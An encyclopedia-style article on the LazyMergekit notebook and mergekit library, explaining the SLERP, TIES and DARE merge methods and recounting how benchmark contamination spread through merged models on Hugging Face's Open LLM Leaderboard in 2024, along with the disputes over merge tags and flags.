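# LazyMergekit and the hobbyist model-merging wave of 2024

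## What LazyMergekit did and how its merges work

LazyMergekit is a free notebook by the machine-learning engineer Maxime Labonne that combines the weights of existing language models into a new model without training. It runs in Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's machines from a browser, and is a simple front end to mergekit, an open-source library by Charles Goddard. In early 2024 hobbyists used these tools to make large numbers of models, many of which rose to the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Users disagreed over whether the scores reflected ability or leaked test questions. This dispute had already begun in December 2023, before Labonne published a tutorial on merging.

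The hobbyists worked with open-weight models. A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Many hobbyists used relatives of Mistral-7B, a model of about seven billion weights from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral-7B is a base model, which means that its developer trained it to continue text, and it may respond to a question by writing more text like it. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that changes this behaviour. *Everything you need to know about Finetuning and Merging LLMs* (Labonne, 2024) describes the usual order, in which developers train first on pairs of questions and answers and then on examples of preferred and rejected answers. A merge is a model whose weights are computed from those of two or more existing models,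 usually fine-tuned ones, with no training afterwards.

Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open models, also ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which automatically tested and ranked them. Its first version, in use until mid-2024, averaged the scores on six benchmarks, all with public questions. ARC is a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short everyday scene, and MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to college physics. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. Winogrande tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. The Hugging Face page for *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, one of Labonne's merges, lists how many worked examples preceded each question: 25 for ARC, ten for HellaSwag, five for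 MMLU, Winogrande and GSM8K, and none for TruthfulQA.

### The library and the notebook

Goddard created the mergekit repository on 21 August 2023, according to *awesome-llama* on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Arcee AI, a company that trains and adapts language models, later said that he had been experimenting with merging and found that most of the research papers came without code. Labonne's tutorial followed in January 2024. Its original web address, recorded in Scrapbox's *Merge Large Language Models with MergeKit*, contains the date 8 January, and Hugging Face dates its copy to the 9th. On 29 January, McQuade and Goddard (2024) announced in *Arcee AI and mergekit unite* that Goddard was joining Arcee AI and that the company would keep the library open source. Goddard described mergekit's original aim as "a platform for experimentation that anyone can use, even with low-end hardware".

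The date of the notebook itself is less certain, but the turn of the year seems the best estimate. *LLM 模型融合实践指南*, the Chinese edition of Labonne's tutorial, already recommends LazyMergekit as the easy way to run mergekit, so the notebook was probably online by 8 or 9 January 2024, unless Labonne added the link in a later revision. It may be slightly older. The tutorial's example merge, Marcoro14-7B-slerp, carries the tag "lazymergekit", and the hosting company Featherless, in *Marcoro14 7B slerp* (2023), gives the model's publication date as 29 December 2023. But the tag is weak evidence, since the file history of Hugging Face's *Marcoro14-7B-slerp* shows that the description changed after the first upload.

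The user first writes a configuration, a short YAML file that names the parent models, the merge method and a few numerical settings. The tutorial gives code for the remaining steps. The first cell installs mergekit, and the next saves the configuration and passes it to mergekit's command, which downloads the parents and computes the new weights. Labonne said this takes about ten minutes. *Mearge LLMs with mergekit*, another user's near-copy of the tutorial, includes the log of a run that merged two 7B models in four minutes and 22 seconds on a Colab machine with a modest T4 graphics processor. The run took 291 steps, the same as the number of weight tensors (blocks of weights, such as one matrix in one layer) in Mistral-7B.

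A template then produces the model card, the description that visitors see on Hugging Face. It fills in the parents' names and the complete configuration, and adds the tags "merge", "mergekit" and "lazymergekit" along with a tag for each parent. The last cell creates a page under the user's account and uploads everything. Anyone could use this record to identify the direct parents and repeat the merge, or change one number in it. The record did not cover the parents' own parents or anyone's training data. The tutorial's template also inserted an Apache 2.0 licence without checking the parents' licences; the page for Marcoro14-7B-slerp now carries a non-commercial licence.

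Memory would normally have made this impossible on a free machine. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up about 14 GB, so two parents need about 28 GB, but a free Colab machine has only about 13 GB. mergekit never holds a whole model in memory. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes how the library turns a merge into a graph of small operations and orders them to keep as few tensors in memory as possible. It loads only the tensors each operation needs and discards intermediate results once no remaining operation depends on them. The largest tensors in Mistral-7B are the two tables that link the vocabulary to the model's internal numbers. Each table has 32,000 by 4,096 entries and takes up roughly 260 MB at two bytes per entry, so loading the same table from both parents takes about half a gigabyte. According to the README of Arcee AI's *mergekit*,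 merges can run on an ordinary processor alone, or on a graphics card with as little as 8 GB of memory. Running the finished model still requires a decent GPU.

Arcee AI still maintains the library in 2026, though development has slowed. Ecosyste.ms recorded a release, version 0.1.5, in October 2026, and 32 commits by 15 people over the preceding year. The project has 311 commits in total, 249 of them by Goddard. Around the time of version 0.1 in early 2025, Arcee AI moved mergekit to the Business Source License, which restricts commercial use by competitors. At least one developer responded by starting a separate version, *mergekitty*, available on PyPI, from the last code under the old licence. Atkins (2025), in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*, announced the return to the GNU Lesser General Public License on 31 October 2025 and acknowledged that the custom terms had put people off. The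 number of merge methods listed in the README grew from eight in a 2024 copy to 18 in the version online in March 2026. Researchers still use the library. For example, *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) used it to merge models on a single GPU.

### SLERP and the Marcoro14 configuration

When Labonne wrote the tutorial, the most popular method was SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation. It comes from a 1985 paper by Ken Shoemake on computer animation. The simplest way to blend two models is to average each weight with its counterpart, which amounts to moving along the straight line between them. SLERP moves along an arc instead. For two corresponding weight tensors $a$ and $b$, which the method treats as long vectors, *Querit-Reranker* (2026) gives the formula as

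$$\operatorname{slerp}(a,b;t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b,\qquad \Omega=\arccos\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $t$, between 0 and 1, sets how far along the arc the result lies. Mergekit scales copies of both vectors to length 1 and finds the angle from their dot product. If the vectors are almost parallel, it interpolates along a straight line instead. Otherwise it calculates the two fractions in the formula, multiplies the original vectors by them and adds the products.

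For the perpendicular unit vectors $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$ with $t=0.5$, both fractions equal $\sin 45°/\sin 90°\approx 0.71$. The result is $(0.71, 0.71)$, which also has length 1. The plain average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 0.71. Labonne gave this shrinkage as one reason to prefer SLERP, and added that the direction of a weight vector often carries more information than its length.

This may not matter much for real merges. The average of two unit vectors at angle $\Omega$ has length $\cos(\Omega/2)$, so at 10 degrees it is still 0.996. The angles between fine-tunes of one base model are probably small, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that the changes were usually within 0.002. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the arc often passes through better-performing models than the straight line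 does, but when they merged a medical model with a chat model, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks.

SLERP takes only two models at a time. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* leaves it out of three-way comparisons because the result would depend on the order in which the models were merged. Hobbyists combined more than two models by using already merged models as inputs to new merges.

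A configuration could specify more than a single value of $t$, as the one for Marcoro14-7B-slerp does. The model's parents are Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, which is itself a merge. Both parents have 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP part, which then processes each position separately. The configuration lists five values of $t$ for the attention weights and five for the MLP weights. mergekit spreads each set of five values evenly across the layers and interpolates between them.

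| Position in the network | $t$ for attention | $t$ for MLP |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0 | 1 |
| One quarter of the way | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halfway | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Last layer | 1 | 0 |

In a SLERP configuration, the field `base_model` names the parent whose weights are used unchanged when $t$ is 0. Here that is Marcoroni-7B-v3, which is a fine-tune and not a base model in the usual sense. So the first layer of Marcoro14 has the attention weights of Marcoroni and the MLP weights of the other parent, and the last layer has the reverse. An eighth of the way through the layers, between the first two rows of the table, $t$ is 0.25 for attention and 0.75 for the MLP. All remaining weights, such as the vocabulary tables, use 0.5. The average of $t$ over all layers is also about 0.5 for both attention and the MLP, so the two parents contribute about equally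 and the schedule only changes where each contributes.

Labonne called this a classic configuration and gave no reason for the particular numbers, but others reused them widely. Arcee AI's *How to Merge Llama3 Using MergeKit* repeats them for a different family of models. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) follows the tutorial's workflow, again with a $t$ that varies by layer, for Portuguese versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5. One user wrote on Scrapbox that they could not repeat the original merge because the page of Marcoroni-7B-v3 had disappeared.

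### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

TIES and DARE work with the changes that fine-tuning made, and leave the shared starting point alone. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the term task vector for the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Adding $\tau$ back to the base model recovers the fine-tuned model. Adding the task vectors of several fine-tunes, usually scaled by a factor $\lambda$, gives a merge that may have the skills of all of them. But the vectors can interfere. One fine-tune may have raised a weight that another lowered, and many of the changes are little more than noise.

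*TIES-Merging* (2023) addressed both problems. The method first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. In mergekit the user controls this with a number called density, the share of changes to keep. If a fine-tune changed four weights by 0.4, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.01, a density of 0.5 keeps the first two and returns the other two weights to their base values. TIES then adds up the surviving changes to each weight across all the models and takes the sign of the total. Finally it averages the changes that have this sign and ignores the rest. For a single weight, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) writes the outcome as

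$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\hat\tau_i,$$

where $\hat\tau_i$ is the trimmed change from model $i$ and $A$ is the set of models whose change has the winning sign.

Suppose three fine-tunes changed one weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, and all three changes survived the trimming. They add up to +0.5, so TIES chooses the positive sign, drops the −0.1 and averages the other two changes. With $\lambda=1$, this gives +0.3, whereas a plain average would have given about +0.17. Because TIES uses the sign of the sum, one large change can outweigh two small ones. Changes of +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5 add up to −0.3, so TIES would keep only the −0.5.

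Labonne's example configuration applies TIES to two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B with a density of 0.5 and weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The weights do not add up to 1, so mergekit rescales them, effectively to 0.625 and 0.375 wherever both models contribute. Unlike SLERP, TIES can merge more than two models at once.

DARE, the method of Yu and colleagues, thins out the task vectors at random. The name stands for "drop and rescale". Each change $\delta$ has a probability $p$ of becoming zero, and the method divides every change that remains by $1-p$:

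$$\hat\delta=\frac{(1-m)\,\delta}{1-p},\qquad m\sim\text{Bernoulli}(p).$$

mergekit's density is $1-p$. In the tutorial's DARE configuration it is 0.53, so each change has a 47% chance of disappearing. A change of 0.10 that survives becomes $0.10/0.53\approx 0.189$. Its expected value is $0.53\times 0.189 + 0.47\times 0 = 0.10$, the same as before. Yu and colleagues use this fact to prove that the expected output of a linear layer, the basic operation in these networks, also stays the same. The guarantee covers the average over many random draws; any one draw will miss it by some amount.

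Surprisingly, Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes from fine-tuned models at random, and in some cases 99%, with little loss in performance. Without the rescaling, dropping 30 or 40% already made the models noticeably worse. The method works only when the changes are small. It broke down on models that developers had trained further on large amounts of new text, where the changes reached about 0.03.

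DARE only prepares the task vectors, so merging needs a further step to combine them. mergekit offers `dare_linear`, which adds them up, and `dare_ties`, which uses the sign rule from TIES. Labonne used `dare_ties` to merge three relatives of Mistral-7B, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The density was 0.53, slightly above what the DARE paper recommended. Labonne said this seemed to give consistently better results and linked to a discussion among mergekit users. This number spread too. An example on the Hugging Face page of a hobbyist group, the Merge Crew, uses the same 0.53, and the page links to both the notebook and the tutorial. A member later added a fixed random seed to the example. Without one, two runs of the same configuration drop different changes and produce different models.

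### Why the parents need a common ancestor

All of these methods combine each weight in one model with the weight at the same position in another. The parents therefore need the same architecture, meaning the same number and type of layers with tensors of the same shape. Normally they also need the same base model, because the same function can sit in different places in different networks. Swapping two neurons inside a layer, together with their connections, reorders the weights without changing what the network computes. Two networks that began from separate random weights are unlikely to have the same function in the same place, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tunes of Mistral-7B avoid this problem because they all inherit one arrangement and move only slightly away from it. Goddard and colleagues note that some methods first try to line up the neurons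 of unrelated models, but that these have been far less successful.

Even closely related models can have different vocabularies, since some fine-tunes add special tokens to mark the turns of a conversation. By default, the 2024 version of mergekit cut the vocabulary tables down to the smallest size among the parent models, so a merge could lose what one of them had learned about its extra tokens. An optional setting combined the vocabularies, though Arcee AI warned that it was experimental.

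mergekit can also build models without blending any weights. A layer-stacked model, or "frankenmerge", consists of whole layers copied unchanged from one or more models and placed on top of each other, as when Labonne put eight layers of one 7B model on top of all 32 layers of another to get a model of about nine billion weights. A mixture assembled from existing models, or "Franken-MoE", keeps the MLP parts of several fine-tunes side by side as "experts" and adds a router that decides which of them process each token.

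## What model ancestries and contamination tests showed

Nobody has an exact count of the merges made during the wave. In 2024 Goddard and colleagues put the number of models merged with mergekit in the thousands, which made merges a small group on Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) and found merges considerably rarer than fine-tunes, quantizations (compressed copies) and adapters (small add-on sets of weights). But people reused merges heavily. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues estimated in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that the descendants of a merged language model had on average 30% more downloads than the descendants of its unmerged siblings.

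One way to count merges is by the tags that LazyMergekit writes into model cards, though no such tally for early 2024 seems to exist. It would miss many merges. For example, the mergekit community account on Hugging Face collects merges made with a web front end, MergeKit GUI, instead of the notebook. Tags also vanish when a user deletes a model, and a fine-tune of a merge may carry no sign of its origin. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on the site list a parent model. The tally would also include many models that hardly anyone used. The download study *Economies of Open Intelligence* excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removes more than half of the 1.88 million on the site.

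The share of merges on the whole Open LLM Leaderboard is uncertain too. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has about 7,260 rows in its main table, and which of them count as merges depends on how uploaders labelled them. Merges were common at the top of the ranking. In December 2023, a user searched the 20 highest-ranked models for signs of a leak and listed ten. As far as the user could tell, seven of the ten were merges or descended from merges, so these made up at least about a third of the top 20.

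### How TruthfulQA prompts reached the merges

The list appeared in a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. UltraFeedback and Nectar are collections of prompts, each with several ranked answers. Developers use them for direct preference optimization (DPO), fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer. Both collections contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. Nectar has a field that names the source of each prompt, so anyone could confirm the overlap there. A user had reported the UltraFeedback overlap in an earlier discussion.

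A developer who trained on either dataset therefore trained on test questions, probably without knowing it. LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, for example, was fine-tuned on Nectar. It became a parent of the merge trinity-v1, which go-bruins-v2.1.1 was built on. GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B then included go-bruins. The contamination could spread without anyone adding more leaked data, because each new model inherited weights that the Nectar training had changed.

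The ranking sped this up because hobbyists picked the highest-scoring models as parents, and a model that had seen test questions was more likely to score high. One user complained of "mergers of mergers" with eight or more models behind them, some of which had been fine-tuned further on contaminated data between merges. After learning about the problem, the maker of Oryx-7B, a merge of go-bruins with the chat model OpenChat, asked Hugging Face how to withdraw it.

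Longer chains were harder to establish. In a forum post asking Hugging Face to flag the model MistralTrix-v1, the user kno10 traced it back through a merge called GML-Mistral-merged-v1, a "quantum" model, go-bruins, trinity-v1 and LeoScorpius to Nectar. Most of these links are documented, but the one through the quantum model is doubtful, because the model card of GML-Mistral-merged-v1 names quantum-v0.01 as a parent, while the evidence of descent from go-bruins concerns quantum-dpo-v0.1. Hugging Face had flagged the other parent, mistral-7b-dpo-v5, but the discussion linked as the reason did not mention that model, and kno10 guessed that it had the same problem as a similar model from the same developer.

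CultriX had made MistralTrix-v1 by fine-tuning GML-Mistral-merged-v1 in about an hour, and did not know that the merge's ancestors might be contaminated. CultriX objected that the merge also did well on the Nous benchmark suite, which does not contain GSM8K. This may be evidence against a GSM8K leak, but not against the TruthfulQA leak that kno10 had traced, because the Nous suite includes TruthfulQA.

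A traced ancestry can mislead if it identifies a dataset but not the version used. The December list included SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, from the Korean company Upstage, because its developers had trained it on UltraFeedback. But according to another note in the discussion, Upstage had used a version from the Allen Institute for AI, which had removed the TruthfulQA prompts. This removed the reason for listing SOLAR and meow, a fine-tune of SOLAR, so two of the ten entries were wrong.

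### The contamination test

Tracing a leak through a dataset requires a record of the training data, while testing the model itself does not. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) call these data-based and model-based approaches in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, and warn that evidence from different approaches is hard to compare. SaylorTwift, who led contamination detection at Hugging Face, ran a model-based test on the models from the December list and reported that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. Hugging Face then decided to flag them.

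This kind of contamination test works because a language model usually assigns unusually high probabilities to text from its training data. The model assigns a probability to each next token, so one can calculate the probability it gives a benchmark question. Some questions are easy for any model to predict because they are short or use common phrases, so the test also needs a reference model, ideally a close relative that was not trained on the benchmark. If the tested model gives a question a much higher probability than the reference model does, this suggests that the question was in its training data.

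One user ran a public program of this kind on trinity-v1, with GSM8K as the benchmark and Mistral-7B as the reference. The program scores each item, with low scores pointing to contamination, and reports the share of items that score below 0.1. For trinity-v1 the share was 0.95. Another user had proposed that Hugging Face run the test on every new model and check by hand any result above 0.9, which would have included trinity-v1.

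The 0.95 is not a 95% probability that trinity-v1 was contaminated, and it doesn't measure how much, if at all, the model's GSM8K score was inflated. Calculating a probability would require knowing how often clean models exceed 0.9, but the cutoff was proposed without an error rate. The documented leak also involved a different benchmark. Trinity-v1 could have been exposed to TruthfulQA prompts through Nectar, but the 0.95 was for GSM8K's arithmetic problems. There may have been a second leak, or the model may have been trained on GSM8K's official training questions, which is legitimate and could have made the similar test questions more predictable.

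The test's result also depends on the reference model. Go-bruins and trinity-v1 had inherited the same training on Nectar, so they might predict the leaked prompts equally well, and a test of go-bruins with trinity-v1 as the reference could miss the leak. Mistral-7B is a better reference because it came before all of the fine-tuning, but it may not be perfectly clean either. The database of Sainz and colleagues included five reports of contamination for Mistral. If Mistral-7B was trained on part of a benchmark, the test would tend to understate contamination in its descendants.

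A user called killawhale2 argued that finding a suitable reference for the test requires knowing the model's lineage, and that with complete lineages Hugging Face could test a handful of popular ancestors instead of every suspicious model. Testing everything would have meant running every model again, because the leaderboard had not saved the token-level outputs that the test uses. Hugging Face also still regarded contamination detection as an open research problem.

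### From Marcoroni to NeuralBeagle14

The evidence of contamination is weaker for the family that includes Labonne's own models than for trinity-v1. That family descends from Marcoroni-7B-v3, one of the two parents of Marcoro14-7B-slerp. In early 2024, rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* described Marcoroni as a DPO fine-tune of MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, a merge that included a version of una-cybertron. Hugging Face had flagged a later version of una-cybertron that shared a dataset with the one in the merge. Another user pointed out that the version in Marcoroni's ancestry had no flag.

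Unusual scores also raised suspicions of contamination. In the December discussion Phil337, a frequent contributor, noted that Marcoroni-7B-v3 scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from, and called this impossible without a leak. That claim was too strong, since Phil337 argued in *Reasoning behind including TruthfulQA?* that a model can also raise its TruthfulQA score by denying more statements, including true ones. An odd score can still be a good reason to investigate. In *Suspiciously High TruthfulQA of Fredithefish/ReasonixPajama-3B-HF*, pankajmathur asked the developer of a three-billion-parameter model about its TruthfulQA score of 55.42, which was high even next to much larger models. The developer confirmed having used parts of ARC and TruthfulQA. rishiraj reported no such confirmation for Marcoroni-7B-v3, which disappeared from Hugging Face without ever being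 flagged.

The other parent of Marcoro14 was Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1. Users had linked version 0.2 of this merge to trinity-v1, which is a reason to suspect version 0.1 but doesn't establish that it had the same link. The data company Argilla fine-tuned Marcoro14, and Labonne merged the resulting model with UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 to make Beagle14-7B. NeuralBeagle14-7B is a fine-tune of Beagle14. A commenter on the essay by rishiraj called both Beagle models "definitely contaminated" because of this ancestry. "Probably exposed" would have been fairer, since the case rested on suspicions about Marcoroni and the Merge-14 model, and the commenter conceded there was no proof against UNA-TheBeagle.

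Labonne replied that all of these models, including his own, should get flags, and wrote, "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models". He said he was trying to rebuild his "merge pyramid" on healthier foundations, citing the new merge Darewin-7B as an example. He also argued that TruthfulQA and GSM8K were bad benchmarks and that the current merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models. His admission is good evidence that he had not known about the problem, but weaker evidence that the models were contaminated, because he was relying on the same ancestry as everyone else and offered no new test.

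The user udkai openly described their 7B model Turdus as a "less contaminated version". They also reported that its scores on the five benchmarks other than Winogrande were 0.2% higher than those of the underlying model, which implies that the contamination concerned Winogrande. This is much better evidence than a model's ancestry, because it comes from the person who did the training and indicates which benchmark was affected.

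However, disclosure did not stop others from using Turdus. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed several merges that contained it and others that contained Garrulus, a related model. At least one of the Garrulus merges had already become a parent of another merge. Hugging Face flagged the listed models. The collection *Recent lazymerges* by dfurman includes GarrulusMarcoro-7B, whose name suggests that it joined Garrulus to the Marcoro line.

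MichaelKarpe had treated NeuralBeagle14 as the best clean 7B model, since every 7B model with a higher average appeared to be contaminated. The commenter on rishiraj's essay, however, called NeuralBeagle14 contaminated. The two judgments used different standards. The evidence against Turdus was an author's disclosure, while the only evidence against NeuralBeagle14 was its ancestry. But according to Yu and colleagues, both models derive from Beagle14, so anyone who counts ancestry against one has to count it against the other.

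Academic researchers also used models from this family. Yu and colleagues merged NeuralBeagle14 with Turdus to make supermario_v1, one of two 7B models they built to demonstrate DARE on the leaderboard. They dropped 30% of the changes at random and scaled the combined task vectors by 0.8. Turdus had no leaderboard results available, so they reported Beagle14's scores in its place. The result may still be useful evidence about DARE, but a high average for this merge is poor evidence of general ability because one parent had a disclosed leak and both had a suspect ancestor.

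### From exposure to inflated scores

A model's ancestry can show how test questions could have reached it. Horwitz and colleagues describe a descendant as implicitly inheriting the training data of its ancestors, which seems right as a description of exposure. But ancestry does not show how much, if at all, that exposure inflated the descendant's score. The effect depends on how many test prompts the dataset contained, how often the developer trained on them, and whether the preferred answers matched the benchmark's. One user asked what percentage of TruthfulQA prompts had been in the data, and nobody in the discussion answered.

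Merging adds to the uncertainty. Marcoro14 took about half of its weights from each parent, so if Beagle14 also blended its parents equally, Marcoroni contributed only about a quarter of Beagle14's weights. But a memorized answer does not fade in proportion to the weights. It might survive a merge almost intact, particularly if both parents had learned it, or it might disappear. Later fine-tuning can change it again.

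Horwitz and colleagues studied 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B, only 300 of which had TruthfulQA scores in their data. They estimated a model's score by averaging those of its nearest relatives, which worked surprisingly well. Inherited contamination and inherited ability would both produce this pattern, so similar scores within a family do not show which one is responsible either.

The leaderboard's arithmetic does at least limit what a leak could do to a ranking. The Hugging Face page for Marcoro14 gives its six scores, and the average is

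$$\frac{69.80+87.13+65.11+63.54+81.61+70.89}{6}=73.01.$$

The average gives equal weight to ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K, so six inflated points on TruthfulQA would add one point to it. Correcting for that would lower Marcoro14's average from 73.01 to 72.01, and if its GSM8K score was also six points too high, the average would fall to 71.01. One or two points could matter a great deal among closely ranked 7B models, but they could not turn a poor model into a leading one.

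Some of the larger claims of score inflation look doubtful. In the December discussion, Phil337 estimated that the true average of go-bruins was about 66 instead of 75. A nine-point gap in the average requires 54 inflated points across the six tests. Phil337 named ARC, TruthfulQA and GSM8K as the scores that were too high, so those three would have to be inflated by an average of 18 points each. In support, Phil337 cited models that scored five or more points lower on these tests but seemed better in use. Five points on each of three tests would account for only 2.5 points of the average.

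Labonne also compared Marcoro14 with OpenHermes-2.5, a popular fine-tune of Mistral-7B, on the Nous suite. The suite averages four scores, three of which are averages over several tests.

| Part of the Nous suite | OpenHermes-2.5 | Marcoro14 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (questions from human exams) | 43.07 | 44.66 | 1.59 |
| GPT4All (common sense and reading) | 73.12 | 76.24 | 3.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.04 | 64.15 | 11.11 |
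| BIG-bench (mixed reasoning tasks) | 40.96 | 45.64 | 4.68 |
| Average | 52.57 | 57.67 | 5.10 |

The four gains add up to 20.5 points, and TruthfulQA accounts for 54% of that total. The benchmark has 817 questions, according to Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, so its gain of 11.11 points is equivalent to about 91 questions. The gain is statistically significant, since it is far larger than the standard error of 1.52 points that Labonne reported for Marcoro14's score, but TruthfulQA is also the benchmark with the best-documented leak.

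Without TruthfulQA, Marcoro14 still leads OpenHermes-2.5 by an average of 3.1 points. Part of this lead comes from GPT4All, which shares three tests with the leaderboard because it includes versions of ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The average gain on AGIEval and BIG-bench, which do not have this overlap, is also 3.1 points. The AGIEval gain of 1.59 may be mostly noise, since the standard errors of its eight parts imply an error of about one point for Marcoro14's score alone. BIG-bench provides better evidence of a real improvement. But OpenHermes-2.5 was not one of Marcoro14's two direct parents, so even a real improvement over it could have come from better fine-tuning in the parents rather than from the merge.

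## How Hugging Face and model makers disputed the rules

People who trained their own models objected to being outranked by merges, even when contamination was not involved. Around the time of the December 2023 discussion, ajibawa-2023 posted *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, asking Hugging Face to rank merges separately. The user wrote that trainers put all their effort into a full fine-tune, and soon afterwards someone merged it with other models and took the top places. ajibawa-2023 had nothing against merging and enjoyed some of the results, but thought a second board would make models easier to find.

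Phil337 replied that merging good fine-tunes with different weaknesses gave a better model overall, and was glad that merges existed. Phil337 still wanted clear labels, both for merges and for fine-tunes of other people's fine-tunes, and complained about makers who posted versions 1, 2 and 3 within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point. Another user, brucethemoose, doubted that labels would work. Many makers fine-tuned their merges afterwards, so a model could be both a merge and a fine-tune, and many uploaders barely wrote a model card.

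Hugging Face decided against a separate board because some merges were high quality. It offered a category for merges instead, and said it would have to rely on users' good faith. davanstrien, who was working on the site's model metadata, began adding a "merge" tag to models, and anyone could propose the tag for someone else's model. The leaderboard could then show which models carried it. Phil337 predicted this would change little, since the tag was voluntary and visitors could not yet filter merges out.

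### The merge tag and the flags

Hugging Face later added the filter. It said in the thread *Merge tags for MoE models* that the main view now hid merges and "moerges" (untrained Franken-MoEs) by default. The user who opened the thread had complained that such models held the top three places. Trained mixtures, such as Mistral AI's Mixtral, had a separate filter and stayed visible unless a visitor chose to hide them.

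The filter could only hide merges that were correctly tagged, so makers who tagged theirs honestly lost most of the audience they would have kept by leaving the tag off. Hugging Face responded by flagging merges that lacked the tag. It had decided in December, when a flag meant contamination, to hide flagged models by default. Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, flagged the untagged merges with the help of a volunteer, adamo1139, who set out the rules in *Flagging models with incorrect tags*.

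| What the maker did | Required tag |
|---|---|
| Combined several models without keeping their individual weights | merge |
| Fine-tuned a merge, including someone else's | merge |
| Built a mixture with a merge as one or more of its experts | merge and moe |
| Used a merge tool on the weights of a single model | none, unless the result is a mixture |

The second row made the category much wider than the word suggests, because later training never removed the label. adamo1139's first list in the thread had 13 models, nine described as descendants of merges and four as merges themselves. One of the nine was Labonne's NeuralMarcoro14-7B, a fine-tune of Marcoro14. adamo1139 deliberately left accusations of contamination out of the list, so a flag that resulted from it does not indicate whether test data had leaked into a model's training.

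The maintainers kept a list of flagged models by hand in the leaderboard's code. Each entry, such as the one Habib added in *flag model*, pairs a model's name with the address of the discussion about it. Some users also approached model makers directly. In *Add merge tag*, ThiloteE told one maker that leaving out the tag was "degrading the leaderboard".

Some of the flags were mistakes. The team behind SUS-Chat-34B pointed out that it had fine-tuned the model directly from Yi-34B, without merging. Another user had the same problem with two Yi fine-tunes and noted that even Mistral AI's official Mixtral Instruct had been flagged. Fourrier had told this user that the leaderboard had no way yet to remove a mistaken flag.

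In *False Flagging*, Walmart-the-bag, the maker of Misted-7b, objected to being accused of removing the merge tag, which had not existed when the model came out. Hugging Face replied that the model's card described a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, and promised to lift the flag once Walmart-the-bag added the tag. The objection seems fair, but the model did fall under the rule.

adamo1139 soon noticed that some makers had stopped describing their models. WestSeverus-7B-DPO had only a default model card with no information, and the maker of WestLake-7B-v2 answered questions about its dataset by calling it proprietary. adamo1139 suspected that WestLake was "another contaminated model in hiding". That was a guess, as developers can have other reasons for keeping a dataset private. But the incentive was real, since a maker who disclosed a merge could expect the leaderboard to hide it.

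Fourrier agreed that this was a problem but had no solution. The leaderboard already checked the length of model cards and the presence of some metadata, but it could not force anyone to declare parent models or training data. She thought the large developers were partly responsible because they were sharing less and less about their own models, so hobbyists felt no obligation to do better.

In the discussion of *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, Fourrier said that flagging also took time away from other work on the leaderboard, because the maintainers checked each reported model individually. Fourrier added that they usually did not flag a model after its owner had deleted it, since it no longer appeared in the ranking. This may be why Marcoroni-7B-v3 was never flagged. In the same discussion, fblgit, the maker of una-cybertron, called the flagging a witch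 hunt. fblgit argued that if Hugging Face acted on every suspicion about GSM8K, it would have to flag the top 50 models of that size, so it should replace the benchmark instead. Another user thought Hugging Face shared the blame because it had long known about the problem and had not acted.

### Whether merges deserved to be hidden

Merge makers disliked the Open LLM Leaderboard's default view, which hid merges, even when nobody had accused them of anything. The user gate369 had reached first place several times with models that most visitors never saw. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that grouping merges with flagged and deleted models made merging look shameful, and asked Hugging Face either to show merges or to hide mixtures of experts as well.

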